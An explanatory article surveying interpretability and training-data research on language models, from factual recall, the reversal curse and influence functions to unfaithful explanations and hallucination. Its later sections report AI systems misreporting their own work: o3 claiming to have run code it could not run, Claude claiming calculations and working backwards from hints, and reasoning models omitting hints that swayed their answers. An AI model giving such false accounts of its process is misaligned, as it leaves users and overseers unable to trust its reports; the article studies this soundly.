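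There is some evidence that this also happens outside poetry. Patel and colleagues gave Gemma a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers became active although the text had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River".

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes. The cases are good evidence that a model can work this way, but they don't show how often it does. Understanding one short prompt also took the researchers a few hours.

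Many failures come from holding the attention pattern fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". The model adds "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph completely omits the interesting part, which is how an attention layer found the right word, probably by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features marking B as correct but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

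A copy that produces the right output may still work differently from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means changes in the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one of their examples, the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the method that imitates each layer separately shows Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing one another, while the version used for Haiku collapses this exchange into a single step. Interventions on the original model, like the California swap, are therefore much stronger evidence than the graphs alone.

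Each graph also covers only one prompt, so this one can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about cities in general.

### How a model recalls a single fact

Earlier researchers had studied that broader question using simple facts that need only one step. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on this prompt. They then added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one position in one layer, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

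If restoring a piece of activity brings "Seattle" back, that activity must carry information needed for the answer. Across about a thousand facts, the MLP layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". Attention layers mattered more near the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers store factual associations, and showed that they could change a fact by editing the weights of one such layer. For example, one edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its answers stayed consistent with that location even when they rephrased the question.

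Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers causal tracing identifies are often not the best ones to edit, and that editing other layers can change a fact just as well. This weakens the support from the editing result. Causal tracing shows where information about the Space Needle affects an answer, but it doesn't prove that the fact is stored only there.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked selected attention connections in GPT-2 XL and a larger model, GPT-J, to trace how information moves between positions. They describe recall as a three-step process. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the early MLP layers add many facts associated with Beats Music to the running total at the end of its name, most of them irrelevant to the question. Attention then carries information about the relation,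 "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. In later layers, attention at that position extracts the attribute that fits the relation, and the model answers "Apple".

Graphs are consistent with the broad outline. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer research model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The words "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general, while Jordan's name raised the score of basketball and lowered that of football. (A separate circuit, which responds to familiar names, affects whether an assistant attempts such a question.) The Dallas prompt requires two such recalls, with the result of the first serving as the subject of the second.

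### Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Recall in a language model differs from a database lookup. A database row linking Tom Cruise to his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, can answer a question about either of them. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly named Cruise's mother when asked, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

To test this with facts that no model could have seen before, they invented celebrities and short descriptions of them, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each in 30 different wordings that kept the same order. Then they asked new questions in both directions. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights:

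| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is relatively low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Using larger or smaller models, more data, or extra examples in which the same fact appeared in both orders did not help.

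In the experiment with real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. This gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent in these pairs, GPT-4 gave the right name in only 33% of cases, even though it had ten attempts and needed only one success. Post-training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but Llama models without any post-training were also much better at naming parents than children. This experiment is less conclusive than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names occurred in GPT-4's training text.

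Berglund and colleagues don't settle the cause, but the steps that Geva and colleagues describe suggest a possible one. The model assembles its facts about a subject as it processes the subject's name. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches it to predict her name after his. It can learn this without learning to add "Tom Cruise" to the running total when it processes her name.

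Allen-Zhu and Li published the same finding within days, using models they had trained from scratch. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), they generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each biography gave a date and place of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They pretrained a model on all the biographies, trained it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

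When each person had only one biography, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. With five versions per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to about 97%. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal activity and found that varied text had led it to associate the facts directly with the person's name. With a single version, much of that information became available only after the model had processed the preceding sentences of the biography. So a model that can reproduce a passage word for word may still be unable to answer questions about the facts in it.

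But even after training on varied biographies, the model in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests could almost never name a person from their details unless the pretraining text had put those details before the name.

Changing how models are trained can help them answer reversed questions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues say that more text alone would not fully solve the problem, because most facts are mentioned rarely even in trillions of tokens, and often in only one order.

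The limitation applies to facts a model learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when it was given in the context. An assistant with a search tool can therefore look up Mary Lee Pfeiffer and answer correctly. One that writes out its reasoning may also answer correctly without a search, if it lists some famous actors and recalls the mother of each.

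## Finding the training documents behind an answer

OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, once wrote in an answer that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". Unlike most large AI companies, the institute publishes all of its model's training text, so researchers can look for the documents this sentence came from.

A researcher can trace an answer to training documents by searching the training text for the same words, or by estimating whether the model would still have given the answer if it had been trained without a particular document. These methods reflect different meanings of "came from" and often lead to different documents.

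### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's search tool, which compares an answer with 3.2 billion training documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

For each token in the finished answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the training text. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or split a word, and the software drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows. The software looks up where the answer from that token onward would belong in this list, and the longest match is at one of the two neighbouring entries.

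Many of these runs are everyday phrases. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. For example, three tokens that each make up 1% of the training text have a product of one in a million, and three that each make up 0.01% have a product of one in a trillion. OLMoTrace keeps one run for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 runs for an answer of average length.

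For each remaining run, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents that contain it, picking ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores how well each document matches the question and answer. The user sees the matching words highlighted in the answer, with the documents beside it. The process takes about four and a half seconds. OLMoTrace produced ten documents for the Space Needle sentence.

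The match shows that the model's words occur in its training text, but not that any of the ten documents caused the model to write them. Other pages probably give the same date in different words, and they would also have pushed the weights towards "1962", but an exact search can't find them. If the institute removed all ten documents and trained OLMo again, the model might well write the same sentence. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as citations that support it. Some of the documents are also about the wrong subject. When GPT-4o rated the top five documents for each of 98 conversations, it judged only 55% of them relevant.

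In another example, OLMo correctly solved a competition math problem. One step of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears word for word in the model's post-training data. OLMo may have recalled that line or done the calculation, and the match would look the same either way.

Exact search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many programs share, so OLMoTrace stopped ranking the true source first for longer pieces of code.

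### How much ordinary output matches the web

The researchers who extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama were trying to make it reproduce a book. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how much assistants repeat when the user just wants a letter or an explanation. They gave 3,696 such requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies don't disclose their training text, so Aerni's team searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022 and counted every stretch of at least 50 characters (roughly nine words) in the models' answers that appeared there verbatim.

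These stretches ranged from about 7% of the output for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The rates were similar in more than 70,000 real conversations with older models. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles had the highest average overlap, at over 27%. Half of the short stories the models wrote for prompts from a Reddit forum contained no match.

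Two people could easily write the same 50 characters independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Aerni and colleagues therefore ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted after the models' training. The median human text had no matches in any of the three categories. Human film reviews averaged over 7% matching text, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of matching text, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

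Memorisation explains part of the overlap in the models' output. The overlap was almost twice as high in news articles they wrote about events before their training data ended as in articles about later events. Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In one of the longest, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Telling the models not to copy existing text reduced the average overlap for Llama 3.1 from around 16% to around 6%, but the models still occasionally produced matches of 600 or 700 characters.

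A newer study had access to the actual training text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models, including the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3, and searched everything each model had trained on. These are the shares of outputs that contained a match of at least 50 tokens:

| What the model had to continue | Outputs with a long match |
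|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Most of the matching text in the last row was boilerplate such as licences, code and standard notices, so the result is less alarming than it looks. Even the long matches that everyday sentences did produce were mostly Bible passages, reading exercises or repetitive loops.

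These percentages are not comparable with those of Aerni and colleagues. Fifty tokens is three or four times as long as 50 characters, and Barmina and colleagues count outputs that contain a match instead of the share of text that matches. Their models also had no post-training, which could raise or lower the rate. Still, both studies found that long copies are uncommon in response to ordinary requests. An audit in *Mimir* (2026), a report on a small model trained in English and Danish, found only two matches of 50 tokens or more across 1,000 ordinary prompts.

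### Estimating what a document changed

A researcher could test whether a training document affected an answer by retraining the model without that document and comparing the answer's probability under the two models. Doing this for each of billions of documents would take too much compute. Researchers instead use influence functions, a method from statistics, to estimate the result from a single trained model.

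The estimate uses the same information as a training step, namely how much the loss on a text would change if each weight increased slightly. This list of numbers, one for each weight, is called the gradient and written ∇L. The influence of a document d on an answer a combines their two gradients:

$$I(d, a) = \nabla L(a)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(d)$$

L(d) is the model's loss on the document, and L(a) is its loss on the answer.

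If we leave out H for now, the formula multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. Suppose a model has only two weights. The document's gradient is (0.2, −0.5) and the answer's is (0.4, −0.3), so the influence is 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23. A positive influence means that changing the weights to make the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. Another document, with a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), would have an influence of 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, so learning it should leave the answer's probability unchanged.

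H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training text curves as the weights change. A single document can't move a weight far if moving it would quickly make the model worse at predicting the rest of the text. With a curvature of 1 for the first weight and 5 for the second, the second product shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, and the influence falls from 0.23 to 0.11.

In a real model, H would have a row and a column for each of billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to do so for models with up to 52 billion weights. The study covered only pretraining, so it could identify training text that made the model able to give a response, but it could not explain why the finished assistant preferred one response to another.

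### Facts and worked problems

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve problems. The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from their shared pretraining text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions of a kind it could usually solve, involving simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. The researchers then ranked the documents by their influence on each answer.

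Among the 500 most influential documents, they found one stating the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They attribute the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. For the mathematical problems, they found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A search did find documents in the sample containing the result of at least one step for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, but these documents did not rank among the top 500.

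The documents that influenced answers to the mathematical problems tended to demonstrate a method. For questions about slopes, they included a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice exercise with the formula. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that made one slope answer more probable tended to do the same for the others, although the questions used different numbers. The researchers saw no such pattern for most factual questions.

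This is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure for slopes and were not looking up finished solutions. It is weaker evidence about the training text as a whole, because 5 million documents are a small sample and the models might depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic. They also tested their method by removing influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples.

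*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), a later study of fine-tuning data, supports the same conclusion. It reports that difficult mathematics examples improved a model's programming and that easy programming examples improved its mathematics. Because the examples came from a different field, they could hardly have helped by supplying the answers.

For factual questions, Ruis and colleagues often found no document that stated the answer among the 500 most influential. This happened for nearly half of the smaller model's questions and most of the larger model's. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had already found a similar mismatch between the passages that state a fact and those that most influence the answer. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 160 billion tokens, searched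 all of that text rather than a sample, and compared their influence method with ordinary keyword search on thousands of facts. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact. But passages found by the influence method raised the probability of the correct answer more when the model was trained on them for one more step. Many of these passages never stated the fact and only made a certain kind of answer, or a common name, more likely. The mismatch shrank as models grew and trained on more text.

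In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked influence functions by training a small model on Wikipedia twice. The second time, they left out every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a tested fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. The original model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough. The retrained model failed on 261 of those but still got about 400 right. Some relevant sentences probably slipped through the filter, and a model can also get a fact right by using related facts or favouring common answers.

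For the 261 facts that did depend on the missing sentences, influence functions should have ranked those sentences highly. But only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", partly because the method gives extra weight to very short sentences.

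*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion by repeating part of a model's pretraining with edited documents. The model was less likely to learn a fact when its two halves no longer appeared together, but their appearing together did not account for everything the model learned. The later studies support Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents stating a fact matter, and add that much of the influence on a factual answer comes from text that doesn't state it.

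Influence scores are also uncertain. The formula assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights could reduce the loss, but developers rarely train language models that long. Repetition is another problem, because if a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Each page therefore has little influence, even though together they taught the model the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy among the reasons attribution methods perform poorly, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly predicted what happened when researchers changed the data.

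### Resemblance without a single source

These findings help explain why an answer can read as if it were copied from a particular page when no such page exists. Thousands of encyclopedia articles about buildings begin with the name, location and date of construction, in the same neutral tone. Training on each one shifts the model's weights towards that order and tone. The model can then combine the pattern with facts about another building that it learned from news stories and travel guides. The answer may contain many short exact matches to unrelated documents. Aerni and colleagues found a few outputs that consisted almost entirely of web text, often long pieces from several pages joined together.

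*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a larger example, in which GPT models wrote entire research papers, each from only the title and abstract of a real one. Some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the models' training text. The researchers searched for runs of eight and thirteen words that the generated papers shared with the originals outside the abstracts, and the longest they found were entries in standard reference lists. The models wrote papers on the same topics, in the usual form, without reproducing the originals.

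Even when a single document taught a model something, the model usually can't identify that document, because its weights don't record which text changed them. It can name the source of a famous film quotation only because many texts mention the two together. Far fewer texts do this for less famous quotations, and Aerni and colleagues found that the models credited some quotations correctly but gave others the wrong source or left them without any source.

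Developers can train a model to remember its sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes adding an identifier to each pretraining document, then teaching the model to cite these identifiers. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) found that putting the identifier at the end of the document was not enough. Citation precision rose by up to 30 percentage points when the model was also trained on extra examples that went both from the source to the fact and from the fact to the source. Similarly, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name. Without such training, a model can answer a question correctly and still invent the citation.

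## Adding 36 and 59, and explaining how it was done

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. Asked how it got that, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, and every step is correct, but Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had used a different method.

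### A rough total and a last digit

The attribution graph for 36 + 59, a diagram of the features that contributed to the model's answer, contains two parallel paths. A large model could conceivably memorise all the answers instead, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100.

One path estimates the total. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The researchers compare this 6-and-9 feature to an entry in a lookup table, because Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

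Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. With invented scores, and only three candidates, the two paths might combine like this:

| Candidate | Score from the estimate | Score from the last digit | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 85 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 11.4% |
| 95 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 84.4% |

Neither path carries a 1. The 9 in the tens place comes from the estimate of 92, since 95 is the closest number that ends in 5.

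To work out what each feature does, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Totals near 92 form a diagonal stripe, and pairs ending in 6 and 9 form evenly spaced dots.

### Why the explanation doesn't match

Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in the conversation where Haiku explained its method, to check whether it used the school method there and the two-path method only for a bare sum. They found the same features as for the bare sum.

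By their account, the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of addition by people, and it learned to produce similar ones. Those explanations describe carrying, the method people use on paper, and don't mention anything like a feature for totals near 92. The model learned to add through small adjustments to its weights that made correct totals more probable. Any arrangement of features that achieved this would do, whether or not it matched the explanation the model gives.

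This reading is plausible, but it rests on one example, and Anthropic says only that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning. Although the model's explanation is false as a report of what the model did, anyone can follow it to check that 36 and 59 make 95.

### A publication year that the model calculated

Haiku also uses the 6-and-9 feature in text that does not look like arithmetic. For example, in a table of astronomical measurements, one observation starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature activates just before the end time, and the model predicts minute 45.

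Another example is a reference to an article by K. Whang in the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837. The year comes next, and the model predicts 1995, which is correct. *Polymer* was founded in 1960 and numbered its volumes one per year in its early decades, so a reader who knew that could calculate the year of a volume from that period:

year = 1959 + volume number = 1959 + 36 = 1995

The attribution graph suggests that Haiku does something similar. The graph contains five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from simple sums, as well as groups of features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The researchers then replaced the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9. Since 9 and 9 make 18, the predicted year should then end in 8, and the model did change its prediction to 1998.

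The model could get "1995" right in the reference without having memorised the article, because it had learned roughly when the journal began and how its volumes are numbered. The same sum would give a wrong year for a journal that publishes several volumes a year, and the result would look just as convincing to a reader, who would naturally assume that someone had looked it up. The page number and the author's name follow no such rule, so a model that writes a reference from scratch has to recall them or guess, and guessing produces invented references.

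The model was completing a reference in existing text, and the text supplied everything before the year. The swap shows that the addition features affect the last digit, but some memory of the article could also have contributed to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also could not say how the model recognises that it should add these two numbers.

### Calculations that never happened

Haiku did calculate the sum, although not by carrying the 1 as it described. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often produced claims that it had run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. One such claim was that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that this might happen partly because o3's written reasoning is removed from the context after each reply. If the user then asks how it got a number, the model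 no longer has access to that reasoning and is likely to give the answer a programmer usually would.

Anthropic found a similar case when its researchers traced Claude's internal computations. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, they found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have worked it out, but they found no trace of a calculation. The tracing method misses most of what a model computes, so a calculation may still have taken place. The researchers found more direct evidence when they gave Claude a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it.

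### Whether written reasoning mentions the hint

Many current models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models with reinforcement learning and hope people can use the reasoning to check how a model reached its answer. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what influenced the answer.

Researchers can test one part of this without looking inside the model by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint, including an answer suggested by the user, a visual pattern and metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet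 acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length and detail are poor signs that an explanation is honest. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with open weights. He used 498 questions, and the 41,832 runs correspond to asking each model every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was an answer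 suggested by the user.

These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers define acknowledgment. Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cases where the user suggested an answer, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. He also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap to mean that models recognise the influence of hints but suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. But a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and omits much of it, so the gap alone is weak evidence of suppression.

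The type of hint does not have a simple effect either. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that mentions a hint may still misdescribe the rest of its process, which this kind of test would not detect.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmark questions and looked for contradictions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one thing is larger than another, and "yes" again with the two reversed, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was going to answer "yes" regardless of the reasoning. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

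### Detecting an injected concept

A model's statements about itself may still sometimes reflect what happens inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, tested this by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it detected anything.

The researchers first asked a model to talk about a word and recorded its activity just before it answered. They subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing the word's concept. They then told the model that they might inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, they added the pattern to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Because they had chosen the concept, they knew what a correct report would be.

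Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials when researchers used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to have detected one. The successful reports came before the model had written the injected word, so it could not have inferred the concept by reading its own output. The researchers also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". It did not say "yes" more often, so the patterns weren't just making it more agreeable.

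The model still failed about four times in five, even though the researchers had tuned the conditions for success. When they asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, it showed signs of introspection in just 2 of 50 trials. Opus also described some injected thoughts as unusually intense or out of place, but the experiment could confirm only that it had detected something and named the right concept, so it may have invented the rest. The study suggests that the simplest explanation is a set of narrow mechanisms, perhaps including one that detects unusual activity, rather than a general ability to observe what the network is doing.

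In another experiment in the study, the researchers forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. If they injected the concept of bread into its activity before the forced word, it said that it had meant to write "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. The model was evidently using its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own, since injecting the concept afterwards did not have the same effect. But the reason it gave could not have been the real one, because the researchers had put the word there.

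### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) examines which parts of its activity a model can report. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the pattern of activity that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. They call activity made up of a small number of these patterns the J-space.

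In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The soccer pattern was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

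A model therefore seems unable to directly report much of the information it uses. In another test, Sonnet continued a passage whose lines all had roughly the same width, and it broke the lines in the right place. It must have tracked the number of characters to do this, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65, but the same kind of change did not affect where the model broke its lines.

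This may explain Haiku's answer about carrying the 1. If the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" work like the character count during line-breaking, the model can use them without being able to describe them. The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space before the answer, 49. But swapping number words often failed to change a model's answers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may not capture how the model represents them, since each pattern corresponds to a single token. Even if a model can report an intermediate result, it may not be able to describe how the network calculated it.

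A model can use steps it writes down before its answer to work that answer out, which it can't do with an explanation written afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, Sonnet's scores on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps hold results the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If Haiku had written down the 15 and the carried 1 before answering, it could have used them to reach 95.

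## Why training leads a model to guess a stranger's birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the four researchers. They told it to reply with just the day and month, and only if it knew them. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

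These answers are confabulations in the narrow sense, because they changed each time. The model produced them even though the question included an easy way to decline. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes such guesses statistically likely and that the way developers grade models afterwards makes them persist.

The training loss suggests why a model guesses. Suppose a web page states the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives the true date a probability of 1/365, which adds ln 365, or about 5.9, to the loss. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the dates adds about 10.5. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the even spread. A date drawn from that spread is wrong 364 times in 365.

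### Writing an answer and judging one

To prove something more general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a response with judging whether one is valid. They divide the plausible responses to a question into valid ones and errors. For a birthday, the true date and "I don't know" are valid, and the 364 other dates are errors. They then imagine a quiz where the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half of the items are valid responses, chosen in proportion to how often they occur in the kind of text the model trained on, and the other half are errors picked at random.

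Any language model can take this quiz without further training. Software looks up the probability the model gives to each item and labels the item valid if that probability is above one divided by the number of errors, which here is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The share of wrong labels sets a minimum for how often the model writes errors itself:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

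Here err is the share of the model's own responses that are errors, and err_iiv (short for "is it valid") is the share of quiz items the model labels wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid responses and errors, so for a birthday |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's own responses that score above the threshold and the share of responses from real text that do.

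The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half the quiz, so each wrong date accounts for 1/728 of the items. If the model gives a wrong date a probability above 1/364, it mislabels that date in the quiz and also writes it at least twice as often as the quiz contains it. The model can also mislabel the true date by giving it a probability at or below this threshold. When δ is small, the model must give responses at or below the threshold about as much total probability as real text does. At most two of these responses are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of that total goes to wrong dates.

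For a stranger's birthday, the inequality gives these results for three imaginary models:

| Real text on such questions | The model's response | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a date | Any of 365 dates, equally likely | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I don't know" half the time | "I don't know" half the time, otherwise any date | 0 | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Always gives a date | Always "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |

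Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not be enough, as the second model shows. It outputs "I don't know" as often as people do and guesses the rest of the time. The third model makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its responses no longer match the training text.

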